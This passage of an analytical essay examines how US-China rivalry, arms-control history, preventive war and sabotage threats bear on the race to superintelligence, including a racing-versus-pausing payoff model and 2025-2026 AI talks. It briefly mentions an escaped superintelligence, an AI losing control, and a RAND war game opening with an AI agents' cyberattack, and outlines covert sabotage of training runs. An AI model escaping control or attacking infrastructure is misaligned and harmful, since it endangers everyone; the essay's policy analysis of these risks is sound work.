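Timing does not separate the causes either. Chinese models were catching up at about the same time that the United States elected a president hostile to AI regulation and AI became a much bigger business. If American companies became less careful in those years, any of these changes could explain it. Cautious decisions are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic may have restricted Mythos Preview out of concern for the public, but it may also have wanted to protect its reputation by keeping customers from misusing a powerful product.

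A better study would compare companies that face similar commercial pressure but different degrees of international rivalry. For example, researchers could check whether developers test a system less thoroughly when they expect a similar one from a Chinese competitor than when they expect it from an American one. This would be difficult because companies choose what to publish about their tests, and an American developer usually faces both kinds of competitor at once. A war would make the comparison harder, since the government might become the companies' most important customer, and the fastest way to help the war effort could also be the most profitable.

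## Whether hostile powers can still agree on limits

Two governments that each fear the other is rushing AI development could agree to slow down together. The view that hostility lowers the odds of a good outcome rests partly on the claim that enemies cannot make such an agreement. The longest record of enemies agreeing on limits comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed many arms agreements while preparing for war with each other.

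### How much did Cold War treaties change?

In 1986 the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood reviewed the nuclear agreements and found none that had stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and could have built while the agreement lasted. He thought the SALT II treaty might, at most, have held back the Soviet Union by limiting how many separately aimed warheads its existing missiles could carry. Tomasik, who quotes Greenwood in his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, adds that Greenwood later considered the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles arguably more significant, though it ended one use of a known technology and did not stop new technology from appearing.

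Greenwood's finding still allows treaties to be useful. Some weapons appeal to a country only because its rival might build them, and a treaty can spare both the expense. In 1972 the two superpowers gave up nationwide missile defences. These were costly and unreliable, but each side might have felt obliged to build them if the other had. Whether a treaty could limit superintelligence therefore depends heavily on whether leaders want the technology for its own sake. If they do, the record suggests that no treaty will stop them.

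A country can also sign an agreement and then cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme, later recalled believing that the Americans had a secret one too, and without inspectors nobody could have shown him that he was wrong.

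Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for thirteen years. The Soviet Union had walked out of the talks in 1983, but Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by the time the treaty was signed. The treaty is therefore better evidence that rivals can check on each other than that they can do so when relations are at their worst. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned.

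Cooperation against smallpox began much earlier in the Cold War. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified campaign from 1967, and the disease was eradicated by 1980. According to Alibek, the Soviet Union was also producing smallpox as a weapon. The same government could help with vaccination, which didn't require it to give up any military advantage, and cheat on a weapons ban that did. Sharing alignment methods resembles the vaccine campaign, while an agreement not to train a more powerful AI would require each side to give up much more.

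### Does a near-disaster help?

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington needed about twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments agreed on a direct hotline the following June. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the crisis gave leaders a reason to finish it.

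The reactor accident at Chernobyl in April 1986 also led governments to adopt a convention that September, which requires countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could harm their neighbours. The convention is probably the closest precedent for warnings about AI accidents.

Other scares made things worse. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years, and that October it exploded the largest bomb in history. It also covered up the Sverdlovsk leak. The record is biased too, because all these crises ended without a great-power war, and nobody would cite one that ended in war as evidence that fear brings enemies together.

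Even the Cuban missile crisis had mixed results for arms control. Both sides kept testing underground, and the Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 3,000 warheads at the time to about 40,000 in 1986. Soviet leaders had backed down in public and did not want to do so again.

If transformative AI arrived within a year of a crisis over Taiwan, leaders might be unusually willing to make a deal. But the hotline agreement came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban more than nine, and Ord thinks a common threat unites people for only a few months. Governments would have time to sign few agreements except those diplomats had already drafted. If AI arrived five years after the crisis, the crisis's more important effect might be a crash programme in whichever country had backed down.

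### What survives open war

Rivals have sometimes negotiated while one of them was fighting the other's ally. In May 1972 President Nixon signed arms agreements in Moscow while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union had supplied with air defences. But in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and blamed Western support for Ukraine.

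A direct war between the United States and China would make any agreement harder. Neither side would let enemy inspectors into a data centre that might be a target. Satellites could still detect new construction until someone attacked them, and a neutral country such as Switzerland could carry messages. But China has refused to talk over much less than a war. It cancelled military and climate talks in August 2022, and in February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

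Still, enemies can hold back without negotiating. Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War, and neither used it on the battlefield against the other. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat in 1943. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but one of its leading chemists, Otto Ambros, told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Gas would also have slowed the German army, which depended on rapid movement and on horses.

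Fear of retaliation seems to have done more than law or conscience to limit the use of poison gas in the Second World War. Japan used gas in China, which could not retaliate with gas, and Germany murdered millions of defenceless people in gas chambers.

This kind of restraint would be hard to repeat with superintelligence. Soldiers know when someone has gassed them, but a government might not know that its enemy had begun a forbidden training run. If the resulting AI gave the enemy a decisive advantage, it would be too late to retaliate. The restraint also covered only the use of gas, and both sides kept making it. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas, and the gas killed dozens of people. In a future war, both sides might refrain from using AI to attack each other's nuclear command systems but keep building more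 powerful AI. They would have a reason to stop building it only if they thought the work itself could destroy them.

### When self-interest is enough

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, from May 2026, models that last case. Two countries each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control and causing a disaster for both. A country that pauses and still wins causes no disaster. To each country, its own safe victory is worth 1, its rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, and a disaster is worth −*C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, grows with hostility.

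Suppose the countries are equally capable and *W* is 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing. Another number, *σ*, measures how uncertain the technology is. If *σ* is 0.1, a country that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. This table, calculated from the paper's formulas, shows one country's average payoff.

| Outcome | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
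| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. When *C* is 4, each country should pause if it expects the other to, which is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. When *C* is 10, each country does better by pausing whatever its rival does.

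A country will keep to a mutual pause if:

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

*P* is a country's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. In the example, *C* must be at least 1.6. Once *C* passes about 8.9, pausing is the better choice even if the rival races.

Between those two values, trust matters, but the worse a disaster would be, the less of it is needed. When *C* is 2, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do the same. When *C* is 4, 31% is enough. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore both pause if they fear the technology enough.

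The more hostile the rivals are, the higher *C* has to be for a mutual pause to hold. If *W* is 0.7, *C* has to be only 0.8, half the figure for bitter rivals. The paper caps *W* at 1, but governments at war might see defeat as far worse than getting nothing. If *W* were 2, *C* would have to be about 4.2.

In this model, a wide lead makes the leading country more careful but a joint moratorium harder to reach. Suppose one country has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It would keep to a mutual pause, and would even pause alone once *C* reached about 1. The other country would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.7, because racing is its only real chance of winning.

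Most people would consider human extinction far more than four times as bad as losing a race, so the conditions look easy to meet if leaders also believe that the risk is real. If leaders thought that racing carried a 2% risk instead of 15%, and gave the same advantage in speed, *C* would have to exceed 18 in the example of two equal countries.

The paper's evidence that leaders are becoming more worried is rather weak. It cites open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and government action such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and the polls don't show what Xi Jinping thinks.

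The payoffs may also make a pause look more attractive than a lasting moratorium would be, because the model assumes that one country still ends up with a safe superintelligence after both pause, while under a moratorium neither would. If leaders valued a moratorium at 0, the same as a safe defeat, *C* would have to be at least 5.7 instead of 1.6. Most leaders would presumably value it more than a safe defeat but less than the model's pause, since it would at least leave their country independent.

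### How could each side check?

The model leaves out verification, which the paper acknowledges could make a moratorium impractical even when both governments want one. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Tomasik also quotes, thought no international institution could verify a ban on AI weapons. Inspectors would find it harder to detect work on algorithms than the largest training runs. A few people can improve an algorithm in an ordinary office, which would be as hard to find as a secret biology laboratory, while the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are more like missile factories.

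Bostrom outlines a modest agreement built around those data centres. If American and Chinese projects were about equally close to building dangerous systems, neither could pause alone without falling behind. Both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and use the time to work on critical safety problems, while inspectors confirmed that their biggest AI centres were idle.

Checking that a data centre is idle should be much easier than working out what its chips are computing, because an idle one uses little power and gives off little heat. But companies use many of the same chips to serve their customers, and governments might accept interrupting those services for a few weeks but probably not for years. Smaller sites could also keep working during a halt, and researchers could keep looking for better algorithms. Bostrom's halt would therefore work better as a temporary response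 to a specific, urgent problem than as a permanent ban.

In July 2026 Ord argued that a more ambitious treaty between the United States and China was possible. He thinks sceptics assume that the dangers will stay as abstract as they are now. If AI improves gradually, he argues, leaders will be able to see what existing systems can do, and self-preservation may persuade them to agree once they believe their own families and countries are in danger. He prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that work will restart automatically, whereas someone would have to make the case for ending a moratorium.

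Ord suggests verifying limits through physical inspections, matched cuts in compute, or chips that report their location. He points out that the superpowers once proved they had scrapped bombers by cutting them in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. He says that solution took years of thought, while many people who dismiss AI verification have spent less than a day on it.

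Rival powers would need to bargain carefully over matched cuts in compute. If the United States had 90 units and China had 10, and each destroyed five, the American advantage would grow from 9:1 to 17:1. If each destroyed half, the ratio would stay the same, but the United States would give up nine times as much as China. The INF Treaty is a somewhat encouraging precedent for unequal cuts, because the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did.

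Ord's argument depends on gradual progress. He accepts that if AI sped up its own development, five years of advances might arrive in one, and society could miss the smaller accidents that would otherwise serve as warnings. He also thinks a deal on AI that improves AI may be harder to reach in the near term. His median date for transformative AI, 2038, leaves more than a decade to negotiate, while the forecast by Lifland and colleagues might leave a year. If he is right that common threats unite people only briefly, countries might sign a treaty out of fear but not keep to it.

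A treaty could slow AI development without stopping it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of "AI 2027", for the two countries to slow down together. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments might accept limits more readily if they could still expect so much from AI, but they would also have to manage a huge economic upheaval while policing each other's data centres.

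### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement of principle did not provide for inspections, and neither government was known to want to hand that decision to AI.

Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the results were mostly about trade. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) first lists commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, China's retaliation against American chip companies and access to the Chinese market.

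*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed to begin new talks on AI safety during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks could also help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses. This gives a suspicious government a reason to attend, though it may make the other side less open.

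On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

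Xi then made a state visit to the United States, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, confirmed both. The Chinese text refers to AI, while the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. His term does not mean that the two countries have begun negotiating limits on superintelligence in the usual sense.

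The U.S. and Chinese governments did not explain which incidents would justify using the AI incident channel or what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the November talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

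These steps are closer to the 1963 hotline than to the test ban, since they do not limit what either country may build. But they show that two governments can start talking about AI accidents while each is trying to beat the other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing develop a habit of talking before they need it. China's refusal to take the US defence secretary's call in 2023 suggests that, without this habit, a channel can go unanswered when it is needed.

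The United States and China would have to strike a bargain to go from warning each other about AI incidents to limiting AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the September talks left out American controls on chip exports. This probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel. But access to chips may be what China wants most, and Washington would find it hard to get Chinese limits on AI without offering something of similar value.

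## Whether advanced AI would itself bring on the war

Building transformative AI soon, while the great powers are still at peace, could avoid any harm that war would do to AI safety, but only if the peace would survive the approach of AI. If a government would attack because its rival was about to build AGI, building AGI two years earlier would probably just bring the attack forward.

### Why a government might attack first

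War destroys lives and wealth, so there is nearly always a settlement that would leave both sides better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why sensible governments sometimes fight anyway. They may not trust each other to keep a settlement. They may hide their strength, and so disagree about who would win. Less often, they may be quarrelling over something they cannot divide.

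A lack of trust can lead to preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival now because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Suppose two equally strong countries quarrel over something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Fighting today is worth 40 to each, so both would prefer an even split. But next year one of them will have AGI and a 90% chance of winning a war. Fighting will then be worth 80 to that country, so it will leave its rival 20 at most. The rival does better by fighting today, which is worth 40. The country that will have AGI could promise to keep the even split, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it had AGI.

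The answer changes if war is more destructive. If each country lost 40 by fighting, war today would be worth only 10 to the weaker one, but that country might keep as much as 50 by waiting. Nuclear weapons make war destructive in this way.

Governments usually keep their promises partly because they expect to deal with each other again. A country with a decisive advantage would have little to fear from anyone it had cheated, so its rivals might distrust its promises and attack before it gained that advantage. Katzke and Futerman therefore count preventive war among the dangers of a race to superintelligence.

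Leaders have considered such attacks before. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. The Stuxnet computer worm did sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment, but it was covert and much less likely to start a war.

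### When no bargain would hold, and when leaders miss one

Rapid progress in AI could prevent any peaceful bargain from lasting. One country might be about to outmatch everyone else, with no way to prove it would respect their independence. Or new technology might let whoever struck first destroy the other side's nuclear weapons. Each government would then have a reason to attack even if both understood the situation perfectly.

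In other cases a workable bargain would exist, but leaders would fail to reach it. They might misjudge the balance of power and hold out for terms they could not get. A government with a secret AI weapon could not demonstrate it without helping its rival to counter it, so the rival might not believe it existed. The only workable deal might also be so complicated and unfamiliar that nobody could come to trust it in time.

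Some leaders might not want a bargain. A dictator who expected AI to keep him in power without other people's support would have less to fear from an unpopular war. National pride could also stop a government from giving any authority to an international body, even if doing so would make its people safer.

People can help the two governments avoid missing a bargain by explaining the situation to both and drafting possible terms in advance. The terms might have to divide power as well as wealth, because governments often want influence for its own sake.

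Knowing what to do is harder when no bargain would hold. AI might eventually help by making promises easier to enforce. For example, both sides might let an AI system inspect a data centre and report only whether its operators had broken the rules. But AI may upset the military balance well before either side trusts it to do this. Shared danger could also help. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American and Chinese paths to AGI as a series of games and finds that accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

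### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the fear of attack could prevent a race to superintelligence. A country that builds a superintelligence could have its rivals at its mercy if it keeps control and would endanger everyone if it doesn't, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no country would try to get far ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

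"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that a state trying to stop a rival's AI project would start with espionage and use harsher methods only if it had to. Insiders or hackers could secretly sabotage a training run so that the finished system performed badly. Training is unpredictable even without sabotage, so the developer might never find out why. The next step would be an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

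A country could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

They want governments to make this standoff safer. Each side should tell the other which actions would provoke which responses, and build its large data centres far from cities. Inspections could show which sites serve only ordinary customers and so pose no threat. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

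If the plan worked, hostility between great powers would delay superintelligence and give alignment researchers more time, without the casualties or chip shortages of a war over Taiwan. But Hendrycks and his co-authors do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, which would let those states later develop AI further without frightening one another.

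Critics doubt that making data centres easy to attack would keep the peace. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises a related plan to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Nuclear deterrence works because enough weapons would survive an attack to retaliate, but vulnerable data centres would not. During a false alarm, a government might attack its rival's data centres, or seize those it could reach, before it lost its own. A supporter of the plan could reply that the missiles needed for retaliation would survive even if the data centres did not. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war.

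### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims. He assumes the United States is ahead, though he notes that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage a rival because Russia has less chance of catching up.

He gives a 70% chance to his first claim, that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Chinese spies could probably follow American progress, but predicting how a system will affect the balance of power is harder than knowing what it can do. Influential people in China also seem more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might notice the danger too late. Or it might decide that its nuclear weapons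 would protect it anyway.

Delaney thinks that if China expected to lose its power, there would be a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. China would have little reason to trust an American promise to respect its independence. But it would also fear retaliation, and might prefer to copy American models and stay close behind.

China might not know when to act, because no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a precise limit. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still makes it more careful. China could also start with small attacks, which would show how seriously it took the danger and leave time to negotiate.

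Finally, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down after such attacks. Most Americans would rather avoid a world war than dominate China, and China might offer to slow down too. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, or refuse to look weak. They might also be able to continue training in underground data centres or across many sites.

Multiplying the three numbers gives about a 25% chance that the threat of sabotage restrains the United States. The same numbers give the chances of the other outcomes.

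| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to lose its power but does not seriously disrupt American AI | 28% |
| China disrupts American AI and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China disrupts American AI and the United States does not back down | 17% |

The outcome in the last row is the most worrying. It would not always lead to war, because the United States might repair the damage and carry on. But if even a third of these cases led to a great-power war, AI would add nearly six percentage points to the chance of one. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and they depend on each other. For example, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

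Delaney does not assume that successful sabotage would be good. People who think alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one, but people who are more afraid of nuclear war, or of a future shared with the Chinese government, might not. The two groups would want opposite policies on computer security. If American companies made their systems almost impossible to hack, they would protect their lead, but China might have to choose between attacking with missiles and doing nothing.

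### Would AGI win wars?

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) doubts that AGI would make victory easy in a war between great powers. Capable opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist has to gamble, and an AGI might choose the best gamble available and still lose. For example, Germany conquered France in 1940 after deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but the French and British could have cut off the German army if they had realised sooner.

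Weisiger thinks faster decisions would not guarantee victory either. In Ukraine, both sides have answered new drones with jamming and netting. An army directed by AGI would keep losing equipment and would depend on how quickly factories could replace it. Even a country that won might struggle to impose its will, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iraq. He concludes that preventive and pre-emptive wars over AGI should be unlikely if leaders understand these limits.

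Fearon makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and Perry World House. To invade a nuclear power safely, a country would need to destroy all of that power's weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from getting through. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it properly. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or keep missile submarines in a deep lake. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the target could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

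North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome.

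These arguments make a quick American or Chinese conquest look unlikely, which weakens the case for attacking first. But the countermeasures would take time to build, and AI might advance faster than a government could hide its missiles. Fearon accepts that restoring a weakened deterrent could create new dangers. He also thinks fear of a first strike could be dangerous in an intense crisis, even if nobody would plan one in calmer times.

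Nuclear deterrence also does not protect a country from a rival losing control of its AI. Chinese missiles that might deter an American invasion would not stop an escaped superintelligence. A Chinese government that accepted everything Weisiger and Fearon say about war could still want to sabotage an American project because it thought the project was unsafe.

### What leaders believe

A government acts on what it expects AGI to do, whether or not the expectation is right. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the conditions that create pressure for a preventive attack. The newsletter Import AI summed up their answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a problem for anyone who wants governments to take AI seriously, because the same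 warning could persuade one leader to negotiate and another to attack.

A simple calculation shows how strong the belief would have to be. Suppose a government thinks there is a chance *p* that its rival's AGI would leave it powerless. An attack has a chance *s* of stopping the project for good and a chance *w* of starting a war that would be just as bad as losing power. Attacking is the better choice if:

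*p* > *w* / (1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *s*))

The figures in this table are invented.

| Type of attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of a ruinous war | Attack if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sabotage | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| Missiles against exposed data centres | 90% | 30% | 32% |
| Missiles against protected data centres | 20% | 30% | 68% |

A government that mostly doubts the power of AGI might still try secret sabotage, because sabotage carries so little risk. It would need to be much more worried about AGI to fire missiles. In practice, governments would probably have to be more worried than this reasoning suggests before taking either step, since most attacks would only delay a project and many leaders would consider nuclear war worse than losing power.

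Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, reaches a similar conclusion in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He thinks major wars will remain the easiest to deter because the harm they would cause is obvious. Small or deniable attacks are harder to prevent, and they can grow into larger ones. He also points out that China might not want to stop American research if it expects to copy the results and use them better.

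According to Mueller, a country can discourage an attack by protecting its AI projects, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals that they have nothing to fear. These approaches partly conflict. In the table, protecting data centres makes missiles less attractive, but Hendrycks and his co-authors want to leave data centres exposed so that rivals feel safe. Some measures avoid this conflict. For example, a government that gets better at tracing secret attacks can deter them without threatening anyone.

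Mueller also advises the United States not to exaggerate the military power of AGI while it is ahead. This may be hard, because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous changes. He developed his approach further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which advises the United States to put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the race or slowing it. The paper suggests making the AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons.

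### What happened in the war games

RAND has tested how people might react to such a crisis. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations for officials, business leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. The players advised the American president, with someone playing the national security adviser. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company said it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

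The players had to judge whether either claim was true and whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even though this would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

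Players who faced the same events gave different advice, which supports Mueller's point about beliefs. But the games tested only American reactions, so they cannot show whether Chinese leaders would attack. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often a real crisis would end in violence.

Another RAND game, Robot Insurgency, began with a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. A government could therefore retaliate against a rival for something an escaped AI had done. It might also mistake a rival's sabotage for an accident, in which case the sabotage would not deter anyone.

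There is still little evidence on these questions. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) noted that AGI's effect on US-China competition had received less rigorous attention than the technology itself.

### Fast and slow progress

If AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, a rival might not notice in time to attack, and it would have no time to bargain. But a government that expected such a jump might attack while it still could. A very fast takeoff is therefore least likely to cause a war if nobody expects it, but governments would then also be least prepared to control the result.

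If takeoff lasted many years, the follower could copy the leader's advances and adjust its nuclear forces, so it would have less reason to fear sudden defeat. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting between a few months and a few years would probably give China time to notice and respond, while still allowing the United States to build a large lead. That probably makes it the most dangerous speed for preventive war.

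Two essays in Kreps and colleagues' collection disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which governments know powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would prefer faster progress that is open enough for governments to follow through test results and the size of training runs. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to their decisions.

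Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, thinks rapid progress is itself a danger. The superpowers had years to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence, but AI could change the balance of power in weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike on incomplete information. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated weapons react to each other faster than people can stop them, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. Mueller is less worried about this because he thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident.

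Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right about the date, the period of uncertainty will be shorter than Kreps fears. But the openness she wants will not come automatically, because competition gives both governments reasons for secrecy.

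Openness can also help an attacker. China would have no reason yet to attack an American project that it could see was years from success, but if it could see that the project was three months from success, it would know when to attack, and probably where. Openness is therefore safer when it comes with limits on what each side may build.

### More time to bargain and more time to attack

Suppose in each year before AGI arrives, there is a 3% chance that one power attacks the other over AI and a 6% chance that they agree on limits. If AGI is two years away, the chance of an attack is about 6% and the chance of an agreement about 11%. If it is ten years away, these rise to about 20% and 41%. Leaving aside the value of extra safety research, the longer wait is better only if the harm from an attack would be less than twice the benefit of an agreement.

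An attack might not stop the AI race. A nuclear war would probably leave many people alive and much of the world's technology intact, and the survivors might rush to build AI because they feared each other more than before. They might instead become more careful with dangerous technology, though this seems more likely after an accidental war than after a deliberate one.

The chances of an attack and of an agreement would also change over time. Governments can start bargaining long before anyone is close to AGI, but they have the most reason to attack when a rival is about to succeed. Extra years early on therefore give more time to bargain and add little danger, while extra months near the end are riskier. Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and then pause could leave a rival facing an almost finished system for months, with a strong reason to attack before the pause ended. A pause would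 be safer if the rival could check that it was real and had a say in how it would end.

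## How to estimate the effect of conditions nobody chooses

Wars and bad AI outcomes may often occur in the same worlds even where neither causes the other, because a race for AI can bring on both. It is therefore easy to confuse the odds of a good outcome in worlds that have a great-power war with the war's effect on those odds. Estimating the effect means comparing a world that has a war with the same world without it. A government deciding what to give up for peace needs to know this effect.

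In 2021 a writer on the EA Forum listed ways a great-power war could affect the distant future and concluded that the overall effect was very difficult to evaluate, partly because nobody knows what AI safety would look like after such a war. The writer no longer endorses the post.

### What a war causes and what only comes with it

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight warns against treating a forecast of what will happen if something occurs as an estimate of what that thing causes. Dynomight's example is vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death only a little.

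Nobody can run a randomised trial of great-power war, but an example with invented figures shows how large the mistake could be.

| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this speed | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a war | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of a good outcome in peace | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of a good outcome with a war | 50% | 70% |

Out of every 100 such worlds, 20 have a war, 15 with fast progress and five with slow. AI turns out well in 11 of those 20 (55%) and in 57 of the 80 peaceful worlds (71%). The gap is 16 percentage points, but war lowers the chance of a good outcome by only 10 points at either speed. The other six points arise because three quarters of the wars happen when progress is fast, and fast progress is more dangerous even in peace.

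In this example, preventing every war would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 68% to 70%. Someone who mistook the 16-point gap for the effect of war would expect a gain of about three points.

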